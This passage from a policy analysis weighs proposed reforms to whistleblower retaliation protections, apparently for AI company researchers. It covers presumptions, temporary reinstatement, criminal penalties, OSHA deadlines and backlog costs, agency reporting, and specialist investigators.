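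- With a presumption, employers lose the unclear cases. Seventy workers win, but only 70 decisions are correct.
- If the presumption also makes innocent employers produce better records, so that they defeat 50 of the 60 bad claims, 50 workers win and 90 decisions are correct.

The third result is plausible, because employers hold most of the records. But a worker who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a disclosure first, and a careful employer could wait until day 91 to retaliate. Comparing California's outcomes before and after it adopted the presumption would be a useful test, and the Labor Commissioner's 2019 figures are a starting point.

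Temporary reinstatement helps a worker get through a long case. Ganz and Koch want courts to grant temporary relief on much the same terms as SB 53. If the company refused to restore her access to its models, a judge could perhaps order it to pay her to stay at home. Two years' salary alone might cost the company more than half a million dollars. That expense would give it a strong reason to settle, whether or not it had retaliated, so OSHA's rate of positive outcomes could rise without its decisions becoming more accurate.

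Ganz and Koch also want criminal penalties for individual managers who retaliate. These might prevent some dismissals but might also make settlement harder, since a manager who risks prosecution has good reason to deny everything.

Deadlines have the weakest record, because OSHA already has them and often misses them. If its cases took 60 days on average, it would have about 550 open at a time at its 2025 workload, compared with the recent estimate of 1,600. The same staff could maintain that level if they finished cases as quickly as new ones arrived, but they would first have to clear about 1,050 old cases. At 23 to 28 completed cases per member of staff each year, clearing them would take roughly 37 to 46 years of one person's work, or $7 million to $9 million at OSHA's average cost per post. Without that money, a strict deadline would mostly encourage investigators to close cases too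 early.

Ganz and Koch want agencies to report how many complaints they received, what happened to them and how long they took. Publishing these figures would cost little and help workers decide where to file. But an agency might screen out more complaints to raise its success rate, so it should also publish the number it screens out.

Specialist investigators are the most direct answer to a company that defends its treatment of a researcher by citing poor work, because they could recognise an excuse that made no technical sense. They would sometimes conclude that the company was right, so legislators should not judge them by how many workers win. Hiring them would require no new law but would be expensive, and outside advice would be enough for most cases.

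None of these changes ensures that investigators call witnesses, which OSHA's Region IX often failed to do, and a stricter deadline could lead them to call even fewer. Supervisors could refuse to close a case until the file showed that someone had tried to reach each important witness, but Region IX's supervisors often neglected their reviews too.
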